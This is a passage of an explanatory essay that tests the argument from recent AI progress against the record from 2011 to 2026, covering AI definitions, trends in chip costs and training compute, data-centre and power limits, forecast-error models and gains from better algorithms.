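# Fifteen years of progress in computing as evidence about human-level machine intelligence

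## The argument from recent progress, and what it needs to show

People who try to predict the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from its recent past. They compare what computers can do now with what they could do ten or fifteen years ago, and infer how much further machines will go. This inference is the argument from recent progress. The usual conclusion is that machines will one day reach human-level machine intelligence, meaning that they will be able to do essentially every cognitive task at least as well as people.

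The years from about 2011 to December 2026 are a good test of the argument. AI changed enormously, and researchers at the start of the period wrote down at the time what machines could not do and what they expected next.

### Computers in 2011 and in December 2026

In 2011 computers already outdid people at some mental work. They searched billions of web pages in under a second and beat the best human chess players. That February, IBM's question-answering system Watson defeated two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Engineers had built each of these programs for one job. Machines were still poor at tasks that most people find effortless. According to Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), no machine could reliably recognise images or language at a human level around 2012.

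Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, listed what a computer would have to know to get the joke in a photograph that most people find funny at a glance. Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, describes the scene: an aide to Barack Obama is weighing himself in a locker room, and the president has put his toe on the scale. A machine would have to recognise a group of people, work out that some of them were reflections in three mirrors, and identify Obama. It would then have to understand scales, weight and practical jokes. Karpathy, then a doctoral student in computer vision, judged the field to be "really, really far away".

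By December 2026 a single system can describe such a photograph, summarise a contract, repair a faulty program and hold a conversation in dozens of languages. The leading systems prove theorems that mathematicians had left open, and finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In December 2022 Our World in Data noted that AI systems still could not produce long, coherent texts. But in late 2025 AI systems wrote most of the prose of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report of some sixty pages. The researchers supplied the outlines, checked the facts and removed errors, including citations of papers that did not exist.

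Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on the methods behind these systems, has used one for research. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave in October 2026, reports that he discussed a thirty-year-old idea of his with OpenAI's GPT. Hinton still had to choose the question and judge what the results meant, but within minutes GPT had designed an experiment, run the code and returned the results, work that would once have taken a week.

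### Neural networks, language models and agents

Most of this change came through one kind of program, the neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on an output. The dog recogniser in *Helping robots see the big picture* works this way. Its first layer responds to edges between light and dark areas, later layers combine these into more complex features, and the last layer outputs "dog" or "not a dog".

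The computer sets the network's weights through training. It runs the network on an example and compares the output with the right answer. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and the computer shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After millions of examples, the network can often classify pictures it has never processed.

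A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and training raises the probability of the one that followed. The model writes by choosing a likely continuation, adding it to the passage and repeating. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems.

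An agent is a language model that uses tools in a series of actions to finish a task. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's text, and the model then writes the next command. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or someone stops it.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument from recent progress runs as follows:

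1. Some years ago, machines could do little of what people do with their minds.
2. Machines now do much of it.
3. The change will continue.
4. Human-level machine intelligence lies on the path of that change.
5. Therefore machines will reach human-level intelligence.

Steps 1 and 2 are historical claims that anyone can check. Step 3 extrapolates the trend beyond the period in which it was measured. Step 4 concerns the trend's direction and is easy to overlook. A trend can continue indefinitely without leading to human-level intelligence. Chess programs, for example, have grown stronger for decades without coming any nearer to holding a conversation. The Decoder (2023) reports that critics of the current methods compare them to climbing a ladder to reach the moon.

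When Hinton left Google in 2023, he gave the *New York Times* a very short version of the argument. He invited readers to compare AI in 2023 with AI five years earlier, then "take the difference and propagate it forwards" (Confino, 2024, *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*). He found the result frightening. He had already changed his own forecast that March, when he said that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 years or less (Prakash, 2023, *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*).

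The forecast from Hinton's rule depends a good deal on which five years it uses. The investor Albert Wenger also argued from recent progress in USV's February 2015 post *Machine Intelligence Progress is Accelerating*. He had been programming for almost 35 years and had found progress towards AI painfully slow for the first 25. In 2004 the best vehicle in a US military research agency's driverless desert race covered barely eight miles. By 2012 Google's driverless cars had covered several hundred thousand miles on public roads. Anyone who had applied Hinton's rule in 2004 would have projected very little progress and missed what came next.

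### Possible, eventual, or by a given date

The argument can support three different conclusions, and they need increasingly strong evidence.

The most modest claim is that human-level machines are possible. Much of the case for it doesn't depend on recent progress, since brains are physical things that produce human-level intelligence. Recent progress adds support because each time a machine does a task that people had thought beyond machines, they have one less reason to think human-level machines impossible. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, see no fundamental obstacle that would limit AI to human level under current methods, broadly understood. This is an informed judgement by people who build such systems, but it isn't a demonstration. They are much less definite about timing, describing themselves as highly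 uncertain and finding powerful AI by 2030 plausible.

The conclusion that human-level machines will come eventually also depends on progress not levelling off below human level, and steady improvement does not guarantee that. Suppose a system scores 50 on some scale and each year closes half of its remaining distance to 100, so that it scores 75, then 87.5, then 93.75. If human level is 110 on that scale, the system will never reach it, even though it improves every year. Work on AI could also slow down for outside reasons. Sarma and colleagues point to the past "winters" of AI research and name conditions that could bring another, including tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. A twenty-year winter would delay human-level machines without ruling them out.

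A forecast for a given date needs the most evidence, because it depends on both the speed of progress and the distance left. Hinton predicted in 2016 that hospitals would no longer need radiologists within five years. In Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview from late 2024, he said that he had been wrong by a factor of two, possibly three, but was still confident that AI would come to read almost all medical scans. If he is right about that, his error doesn't weaken the claim that such machines will come eventually, though it would have badly harmed a hospital that stopped training radiologists in 2016. Urgent warnings depend on dates of this kind. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports one from November 2026, when the AI researcher Paul Christiano spoke of the danger of losing control to AI within three years.

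### Exponential growth and doubling time

Forecasts in computing that give dates are mostly based on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor over any period of a given length. If the quantity doubles every *d* years (its doubling time), it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* years.

A quantity that starts at 1 in 2011 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 in 2021 and 32,768 in 2026. If it doubled every two years, it would reach only about 181 by 2026. On an ordinary chart, the faster curve looks almost flat for most of its length, because the value for 2021 is only 3 percent of the value for 2026. A logarithmic chart gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much height as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. On Our World in Data's logarithmic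 chart of training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, the line bends upwards around 2010.

People have poor intuitions about such growth. Hinton's interviewer at Valence offered a riddle about a pond in which the lilies double every day and cover the whole surface on day 30. They cover half of it on day 29, but on day 20 they cover less than a thousandth, and a visitor would hardly notice them.

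Hinton's phrase about propagating the difference is therefore ambiguous. If a measure rises from 10 to 40 in five years, adding the same difference again gives 70, while multiplying by the same factor gives 160. By the end of 2025 he was using the second method. Fortune (2025) reports him saying that the length of the tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months, and that within a few years AI would do software tasks that take a person a month.

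Sarma and colleagues cite a December 2025 estimate by the evaluation group METR that the model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning it completed half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. Five doublings turn five hours into 160, about a month of full-time work, and at seven months each they take just under three years. Forecasts of this sort are much more sensitive to errors in the rate than to errors in the present level. If METR's figure was too high by a factor of two, the date slips by one doubling, or seven months, but if the true doubling time is fourteen months, it slips by almost three years.

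### Trends in inputs and trends in abilities

Some trends describe the chips, money, data and researchers' time that go into AI, and others describe what the resulting systems can do. Inputs are easier to measure and often follow smooth exponential trends for decades. But the argument is about abilities, and Sarma and colleagues caution that a given level of input does not determine a level of ability.

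The history of neural networks shows that computing power can grow for decades without a matching improvement in results. Hinton showed in 1986 that backpropagation could train networks of many layers, and MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* dates the method's success to 2012, after 26 years of growth in computing power. For most of that time the growth was exponential, but the networks remained disappointing. Hinton told Valence that if he and his colleagues had said in the 1980s that they needed networks a million times larger and a million times more data, it would have sounded like "a pathetic excuse", although it turned out to be correct.

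Rick Korzekwa, writing for the research project AI Impacts, traced how well machines sorted the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Machines took more than 14 years from the first attempts to reach the level of a human beginner, in 2012, and then three years to become better than any human. Faster growth in inputs explains some of the speedup after 2012. Some of it also reflects how people judge progress, because they mainly notice the stretch between a poor human performance and an excellent one.

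Another problem with ability scores is that researchers usually take them from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a score out of 100 cannot keep doubling. Our World in Data adds that the apparent speed of progress depends on when researchers began to compare machines with people, and that systems that beat people on a test can fail in surprising ways outside it.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless expect a loose connection between inputs and general abilities. They assume that general abilities will not make large sudden jumps while inputs grow gradually. That can be true even if individual abilities improve suddenly, since many such improvements at different times may add up to fairly smooth overall progress.

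### What counts as human level

The end point, human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), also has no single definition. Sarma and colleagues collect several definitions, and Shah and colleagues use another. They differ in whom the machine must match and at what.

| Definition | Whom the machine must match | At what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | People in general | Most economically valuable work |
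| High-level machine intelligence, in Müller and Bostrom's survey | A typical human | Most human professions |
| Cognitive equivalence, from Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory |
| "Exceptional AGI", in Shah and colleagues | The 99th percentile of skilled adults | A wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | The best human professionals | Virtually all cognitive tasks |

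The same system can look close to human-level intelligence or far from it, depending on the standard. Hinton told Valence that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could answer an obscure question better than 99 percent of the population, and called it a not very good expert at everything. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, where 100 percent represents a well-educated adult, GPT-4 scored 27 percent. Its successor, GPT-5, scored 57 percent and was seriously weak in long-term memory.

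Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour it was 2116, 69 years later. Both questions were about when such machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted them, but the first was about tasks and the second about whole occupations. Machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every occupation too, so much of the gap probably comes from the wording.

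### Choosing cases for the test

Somebody who picks examples in hindsight can make the argument from recent progress look strong, by citing image recognition after 2012, or weak, by citing the decades of disappointing neural networks before that. Memory is not much help either, because people who have lived with a technology for ten years forget how unlikely it once seemed.

The fairest cases are fields with a record from around 2010 to 2012 to compare with 2026. The record may be a price, a test score, a working prototype, a project's stated goal or a published forecast. Such records exist for computing hardware, algorithms, brain simulation, image and language understanding, mathematics, programming, driving and housework. Progress exceeded expectations in some of these fields and fell well short in others.

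## The cost of computation and the amount used to train AI

Computing hardware has one of the longest and most regular records of progress of any technology, and that progress directly affects AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources used to develop AI, estimated in 2024 that about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models came from making them larger. Computation has become much cheaper since 2011, but the amount developers use to train a single model has grown far faster than the price has fallen.

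### Moore's law and its slowing

Transistors are the tiny switches that do a chip's work. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of them on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40 percent a year, which became known as Moore's law. Farmer and Lafond explain in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) that smaller transistors are also faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient, so people soon applied the law to computing speed, with a doubling every 18 months. In their data, which cover 38 years, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39 percent a year, halving roughly every 17 months.

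Until the mid-2000s, each generation of chips could run at a higher clock speed than the last. Heat then prevented further increases, and clock speeds have stayed at a few billion cycles a second since. Chip makers instead used the extra transistors to perform more operations in parallel. This suits neural networks, whose work consists mostly of multiplications that can be done at the same time. The number of transistors on a chip also began to grow more slowly, and in 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that a doubling was taking closer to two and a half years than two.

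Two Nvidia chips illustrate how much hardware has improved. The GTX 580, a graphics card for video games from November 2010, had 3 billion transistors. The B200, an AI chip announced in March 2024, has 208 billion on two pieces of silicon in one package. That is a doubling every 2.2 years, or every 2.6 years for each piece of silicon. Speed grew much more, from about 1.6 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) a second to about 1,400 times as many. Extra transistors account for a factor of 70. Most of the remaining factor of 20 came from specialisation, since the B200 has circuits built to multiply grids of numbers and works with shorter, less precise numbers than the GTX 580 did.

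Price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys after inflation, improved much less, because the card cost about $500 and the AI chip $30,000 to $40,000. It rose roughly 30-fold in 13 years, or nearly 30 percent a year. This is only a rough guide, because a gaming card and a data-centre chip are different products.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, has a better measure for recent years, based on total spending on AI chips in each quarter. Since 2023 the average dollar has bought about 49 percent more performance each year, a doubling every 1.7 years. Price-performance barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on the period chosen.

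At 49 percent growth a year, a dollar would buy about 400 times as much computation after fifteen years. The computation used to train AI models grew much more, by a factor in the billions.

### Larger data centres

Developers made up much of the difference by buying more chips and wiring them together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, found that the largest had over 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city.

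Those systems are already small by the standards of late 2026. Epoch AI measures a data centre's computing power by the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip model from 2022, needed to match it. On Epoch AI's list, the leading site in August 2024 was equivalent to 80,000 H100s. By November 2026 the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, was equivalent to 1.5 million. The record has doubled about every seven months, and the biggest sites now approach a gigawatt of electrical capacity, enough for roughly a million American homes.

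OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft data center in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of that size every month.

### Estimating training compute

Some developers report the training compute of their models. For the others, Epoch AI uses several methods, which Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes. The preferred one is to count operations. Training a language model takes about six operations for each weight and each piece of text that the model processes: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on some 300 billion pieces of text, and multiplying these together gives about 3.15×10^23 FLOP. (The exponent gives the number of zeros, so 10^23 is a one followed by 23 zeros.)

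If the developer keeps those details secret, the total may still be estimated from the hardware, if that is known. Suppose 30,000 H100s ran for 45 days. Each can do about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. The total would be about 4.7×10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the estimate for GPT-4.

The estimates vary greatly in quality. Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges extend a factor of 3 either way for estimates it calls "confident", 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. It bases some estimates on a model's benchmark scores. Researchers can't use those estimates to test whether more computation produces better scores, because Epoch AI already assumed that it does when making them.

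### Growth since 2010

Epoch AI measures the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each notable model's training compute against its publication date. A model counts as notable if it set a record, was widely cited or used, had historical importance or cost a great deal to train. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, although the regression table published with that figure gives 4.7, with a 90 percent interval from 4.3 to 5.2. Its 2024 analysis found 4.1, and in December 2026 Our World in Data gave 4.3 from the same database.

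Growth of 4.1 times a year compounds to a factor of 1.6 billion over fifteen years. At 4.4 times a year the factor is 4.5 billion, and at 4.7 times it is 12 billion.

Growth was less even among the largest models. For models in the top ten by training compute when they came out, Epoch AI found that compute grew 5.3 times a year from 2010 to May 2024, slowing around 2018 to about 4.2 times a year. The slowdown may have occurred because early experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until about 10^22 FLOP, beyond which they needed large, purpose-built clusters. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation, and the size of the slowdown depends on whether the analysis includes two versions of the Go program AlphaGo that used exceptional amounts of computation.

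Language models at first used far less training compute than the largest systems in other fields, and caught up around 2020. Their training compute grew by a factor of about 9.5 a year between 2017 and 2024, but that figure includes catching up as well as growth at the frontier. Since 2020, the training compute of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year (90 percent interval: 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months.

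These rates did reasonably well as forecasts. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020 and multiplying by 4 a year gives 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out with an estimated 2×10^25. Multiplying by 5 gives 3×10^25. This test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the data behind those rates included GPT-4. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for all notable models and 6.9 for the largest, which gives between 8×10^24 and 7×10^25 for GPT-4. The estimate lies within that range, but the upper end is almost nine times the lower after less than three years, and more than a hundred times by September 2026.

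### The smallest network of 2010 and the largest of 2025

The earliest entry in Epoch AI's table for this period is a small vision network from the University of Montreal, published in May 2010 and trained with about 3.5×10^14 FLOP. The largest is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly 1.4 trillion times as much. The fitted trend, growth of 4.4 times a year, gives an increase of only about 4.5 billion times over fifteen years, some 300 times less.

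Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The fitted line runs through the middle of a very wide scatter of models, and the date accounts for only 60 percent of the variation in the logarithm of training compute. The Montreal network is at the bottom of the scatter for 2010 and Grok 4 is at the top for 2025, so comparing them adds the spread among models at both ends to the growth over time. Other pairs from the same table give very different answers.

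| From 2010 | From 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal vision network, the smallest (3.5×10^14) | Grok 4, the largest (5×10^26) | 1.4 trillion |
| Johns Hopkins language model, the largest (5.4×10^16) | Grok 4, the largest (5×10^26) | 9.3 billion |
| Median of 5 models (1.2×10^15) | Median of 22 models (4×10^24) | 3.4 billion |
| Montreal vision network, the smallest (3.5×10^14) | FGN, a weather model, the smallest (9.6×10^21) | 27 million |

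Comparing the largest models with each other, or the median models with each other, gives a result close to the fitted trend. Most of the excess in the first row comes from Grok 4, which used more than 100 times as much computation as the median model of its year, while the Montreal network used about a third as much as the median model of 2010.

According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI's highest estimate of training compute is now about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is less than twice the estimate for Grok 4, released fourteen months earlier. Growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied the record by 6.5 in that time. Growth in the record may have slowed, or the database may lack the largest models. About half of the notable models in it have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading systems.

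These figures also cover only the final training of a model. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thought that developing GPT-5 had probably taken more in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research had risen from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more training computation than GPT-4.5, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 4.5 times higher.

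### Where the growth came from

The computation used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the fraction of that speed achieved and the length of the run. Researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, on two GTX 580 cards for five or six days, using about 4.7×10^17 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra used two billion times as much. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, its training was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips, which were from the Blackwell generation.

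The number of chips thus grew about 50,000-fold and the speed of each about 1,400-fold. Together these account for a 70-million-fold increase, which leaves a factor of nearly 30 for longer training and any difference in how fully the chips were used. If that remaining factor came entirely from longer training, the run lasted about five months. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the growth came from more chips, a third from faster ones and a sixth from longer runs.

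The growth in training compute can also be split into higher spending and cheaper computation. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. If training compute grows by a factor of 5, each dollar must buy about 1.4 times as much computation as the year before, close to the 49 percent a year for AI chips. On the same logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth.

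Engineers have driven down the cost of computation for decades, and they may well continue. Spending on training rose because investors decided to pay more, and it can grow faster than the economy only for a limited time. Projections of training compute therefore depend mostly on assumptions about future budgets.

### How much error to expect from a technology trend

Farmer and Lafond worked out how far wrong a forecast based on a cost trend is likely to be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

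*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the drift and *n* is the shock, whose typical size is *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each shock changes the cost permanently, and the next year's change starts from the new level. In an ordinary trend model, the cost would return to the trend line after a bad year.

The forecaster estimates the drift as the average yearly change over the past *m* years and projects it *h* years ahead. The expected squared error, in logarithms, is then

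*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The *h* in the last bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate however well the forecaster knows the drift. The *h*²/*m* comes from misjudging the drift, and the resulting forecast error grows with every year of the forecast and shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction in front accounts for *K* also being an estimate.

With fifteen years of data and a fifteen-year forecast, the last bracket is 15 + 225/15 = 30 and the fraction is 14/12. The expected squared error is therefore 35*K*², and the typical error is its square root, about 5.9*K*. For transistors, *K* is 0.24 and the drift is −0.50 a year, so costs are forecast to fall by a factor of about 1,800. The typical error is 1.42 in logarithms, or a factor of about 4 in either direction. It would be a factor of 14 with only five years of data, a little over 3 with thirty years,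 and 2.5 even with unlimited data.

Actual forecast errors are larger than the formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond tested their method by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from various past dates, using only the six most recent yearly figures available at each date. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large. A version of the model in which part of each shock carries over into the following year fitted well.

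In that version, the typical error for the transistor example rises to a factor of nearly 7, and the 95 percent range runs from a 40-fold to an 80,000-fold fall in cost. The cost is almost certain to fall, but by a very uncertain amount. The typical error corresponds to reaching a given cost about four years earlier or later than forecast, which matters mainly to forecasts that name a year.

The results support step 3 of the argument from recent progress, that the change will continue, at least for costs. Most of these trends persisted well enough to be useful, though some had clear breaks. But Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster partway through the record would not have known which ones to drop. There was also some sign that progress was slightly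 slower than predicted in forecasts more than eleven years ahead. The technologies that improved fastest had the largest shocks, which made their trends the hardest to forecast.

The model describes the cost of one unit of a technology, but not how many units people will buy. The number of units bought has mattered more for training compute than the cost of each one.

### What could end the growth

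Cost is the most obvious limit on growth in computation. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $433 million on computation in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If spending kept quadrupling every year, it would reach about $160 trillion a year after six more years. That is more than the output of the world economy, so growth at this rate has to end within a few years.

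The companies that build most of the data centres are already near the limit of what they can fund from their own earnings. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Once it does, they must borrow, sell shares or draw on their reserves, and construction depends on lenders and investors who expect AI to be profitable.

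The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than it did. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A sixfold annual increase was never likely to last. Epoch AI notes that signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

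Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the total computing capacity of AI chips in use had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the latest annual growth at 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents grew faster, 4.6-fold in a year, so a shortage would affect the use of AI less than it would affect training.

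If training runs grow fivefold a year while the world's stock of chips grows about 2.5-fold, each record run needs twice as large a share of the stock as the one a year before. Leading developers have had room to increase their share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. But a company that started with an eighth of the chips and doubled its share every year would be using all of them after three years.

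Training also competes with a company's other work for chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a very large run that would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Training a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You called unrealistic. One every three years would require it to grow about 4.6-fold each year.

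Electricity supply limits the size of a training run at a single site. An earlier study by Epoch AI estimated that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which companies were discussing for 2030, would support runs of 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP. This is 11 to 320 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach the lower figure in early 2028 and the upper one in spring 2030. Splitting a run between several sites could postpone the limit.

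A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the sites that will open in 2028 are mostly being planned or built now. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If the computing power of the largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would equal about 6 million H100s by then. This growth will therefore have slowed unless another site overtakes Hyperion.

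Longer training runs cannot help for long either. A developer who starts training today is committed to today's chips and methods, so beyond some length it is better to start later with better ones. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* a year and that the model must be ready at a fixed date. The result of a run of length *L* is then proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), because a longer run has more time but starts earlier, with worse equipment. The result is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. If chips improve by 49 percent a year and better methods triple the value of each operation every year, *g* is about 1.5 and the best length is eight months. Epoch AI has used a model of this kind to estimate the longest run worth doing. GPT-4 took about three months to train, so longer training could add a factor of 3 at most, which is less than one year's growth at the recent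 rate.

None of these limits would stop growth in training compute, because chips would keep getting cheaper. If spending on the largest runs levelled off and price-performance kept improving by 49 percent a year, training compute would grow by 49 percent a year instead of fivefold. At that rate, the next 10,000-fold increase in the training compute of leading language models would take about 23 years, compared with about six for the last one.

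## Gains from better algorithms

An algorithm is a step-by-step method of calculation, and a better one reaches the same result in fewer steps. *Designing a Digital Future*, a December 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, describes a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of about 43 million times. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

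Someone in 1988 who foresaw the faster processors but expected the methods to stay the same would have predicted a running time of a month. Over fifteen years, a factor of 1,000 is a doubling every 18 months, the popular version of Moore's law, while a factor of 43,000 is a doubling roughly every year.

The problem was a linear programming problem, which means finding the best mix of quantities, such as how much of each product a factory should make, within limits on resources such as labour and materials. Profits and costs rise in proportion to the quantities. Airlines, refineries and delivery companies solve such problems every day, so software firms have long competed to solve them faster.

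### Separating algorithms from hardware

Researchers measure the gain from algorithms by running the old and new programs on the same machine. They measure the gain from hardware by running the same program on the old and new machines. The total speed-up is the product of the two gains.

The old program may be too slow to finish, in which case its running time has to be estimated. PCAST's starting figure of 82 years must be such an estimate. Hardware and software also affect each other. A program from 1988 can't use several processors at once, and if a newer one can, part of the apparent algorithmic gain depends on the newer chips.

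*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) looks at comparisons of successive commercial solvers. On fixed hardware, the solvers improved steadily for 21 years, faster than Moore's law. The chief executive of one solver company designed the benchmark and did the analysis, and he had an incentive to find large gains. But the tests also stopped any program that ran too long, which would have happened more often with early solvers. This made the early solvers look faster than they were, and so made the measured gain smaller.

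*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a "time leap challenge" in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested solvers, programs that work out whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so for these programs, twenty years of better algorithms helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

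Koch and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020 on many optimization problems. These problems included mixed-integer ones, in which some quantities, such as the number of planes an airline flies, must be whole numbers. The average gains they found are far below PCAST's figures.

| Problems | Period | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Algorithmic gain per year |
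|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear-programming problem (PCAST) | 1988–2003 | 1,000 | 43,000 | about 100% |
| Linear programming (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 | about 12% |
| Mixed-integer programming (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | about 23% |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of problems. PCAST used a single example and, because it was arguing for research funding, had reason to pick an impressive one. Koch and colleagues averaged over many problems, and warned that their averages understate the progress. Modern solvers finish some problems in seconds that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time, so there is no speedup ratio for those problems to include in the average. Even so, progress in linear programming probably did slow down. A reader of PCAST's report who expected another factor of 43,000 in the following fifteen years would have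 been badly wrong.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) covered a wider range: logical solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers, mixed-integer programming and some machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware, and mostly came in small steps. In PCAST's example, algorithms contributed about one and a half times as much as hardware, counted in doublings, which is well above that range.

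Optimization may also be an unusually favourable field. Korzekwa's colleagues at AI Impacts point out that people singled out mixed-integer programming after it had improved a great deal, and that progress on other optimization problems was less consistent. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) avoided this selection by tracing 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and research papers. About half had improved little or not at all. For problems of moderate size, 30 to 43 percent had improved at least as fast as hardware.

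### Training image models with less computation

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in neural networks by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much computation it takes to train a network to reach it. Hernandez and Brown chose the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, developers could match it with 44 times less training compute, so the compute required had halved about every 15 months. Over the same seven years, hardware performance that doubled every two years would have improved by a factor of 11. Multiplying the two gains gives a factor of about 500, so measuring hardware alone would have missed most of the improvement.

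Hernandez and Brown measured progress from the first network to reach the chosen accuracy, whereas PCAST started fifteen years before anyone could solve its problem in a minute. Most of PCAST's gain therefore came while the problem was still impractical to solve. Measuring from the first success leaves out this earlier progress, which often makes the success possible.

### Loss and scaling laws

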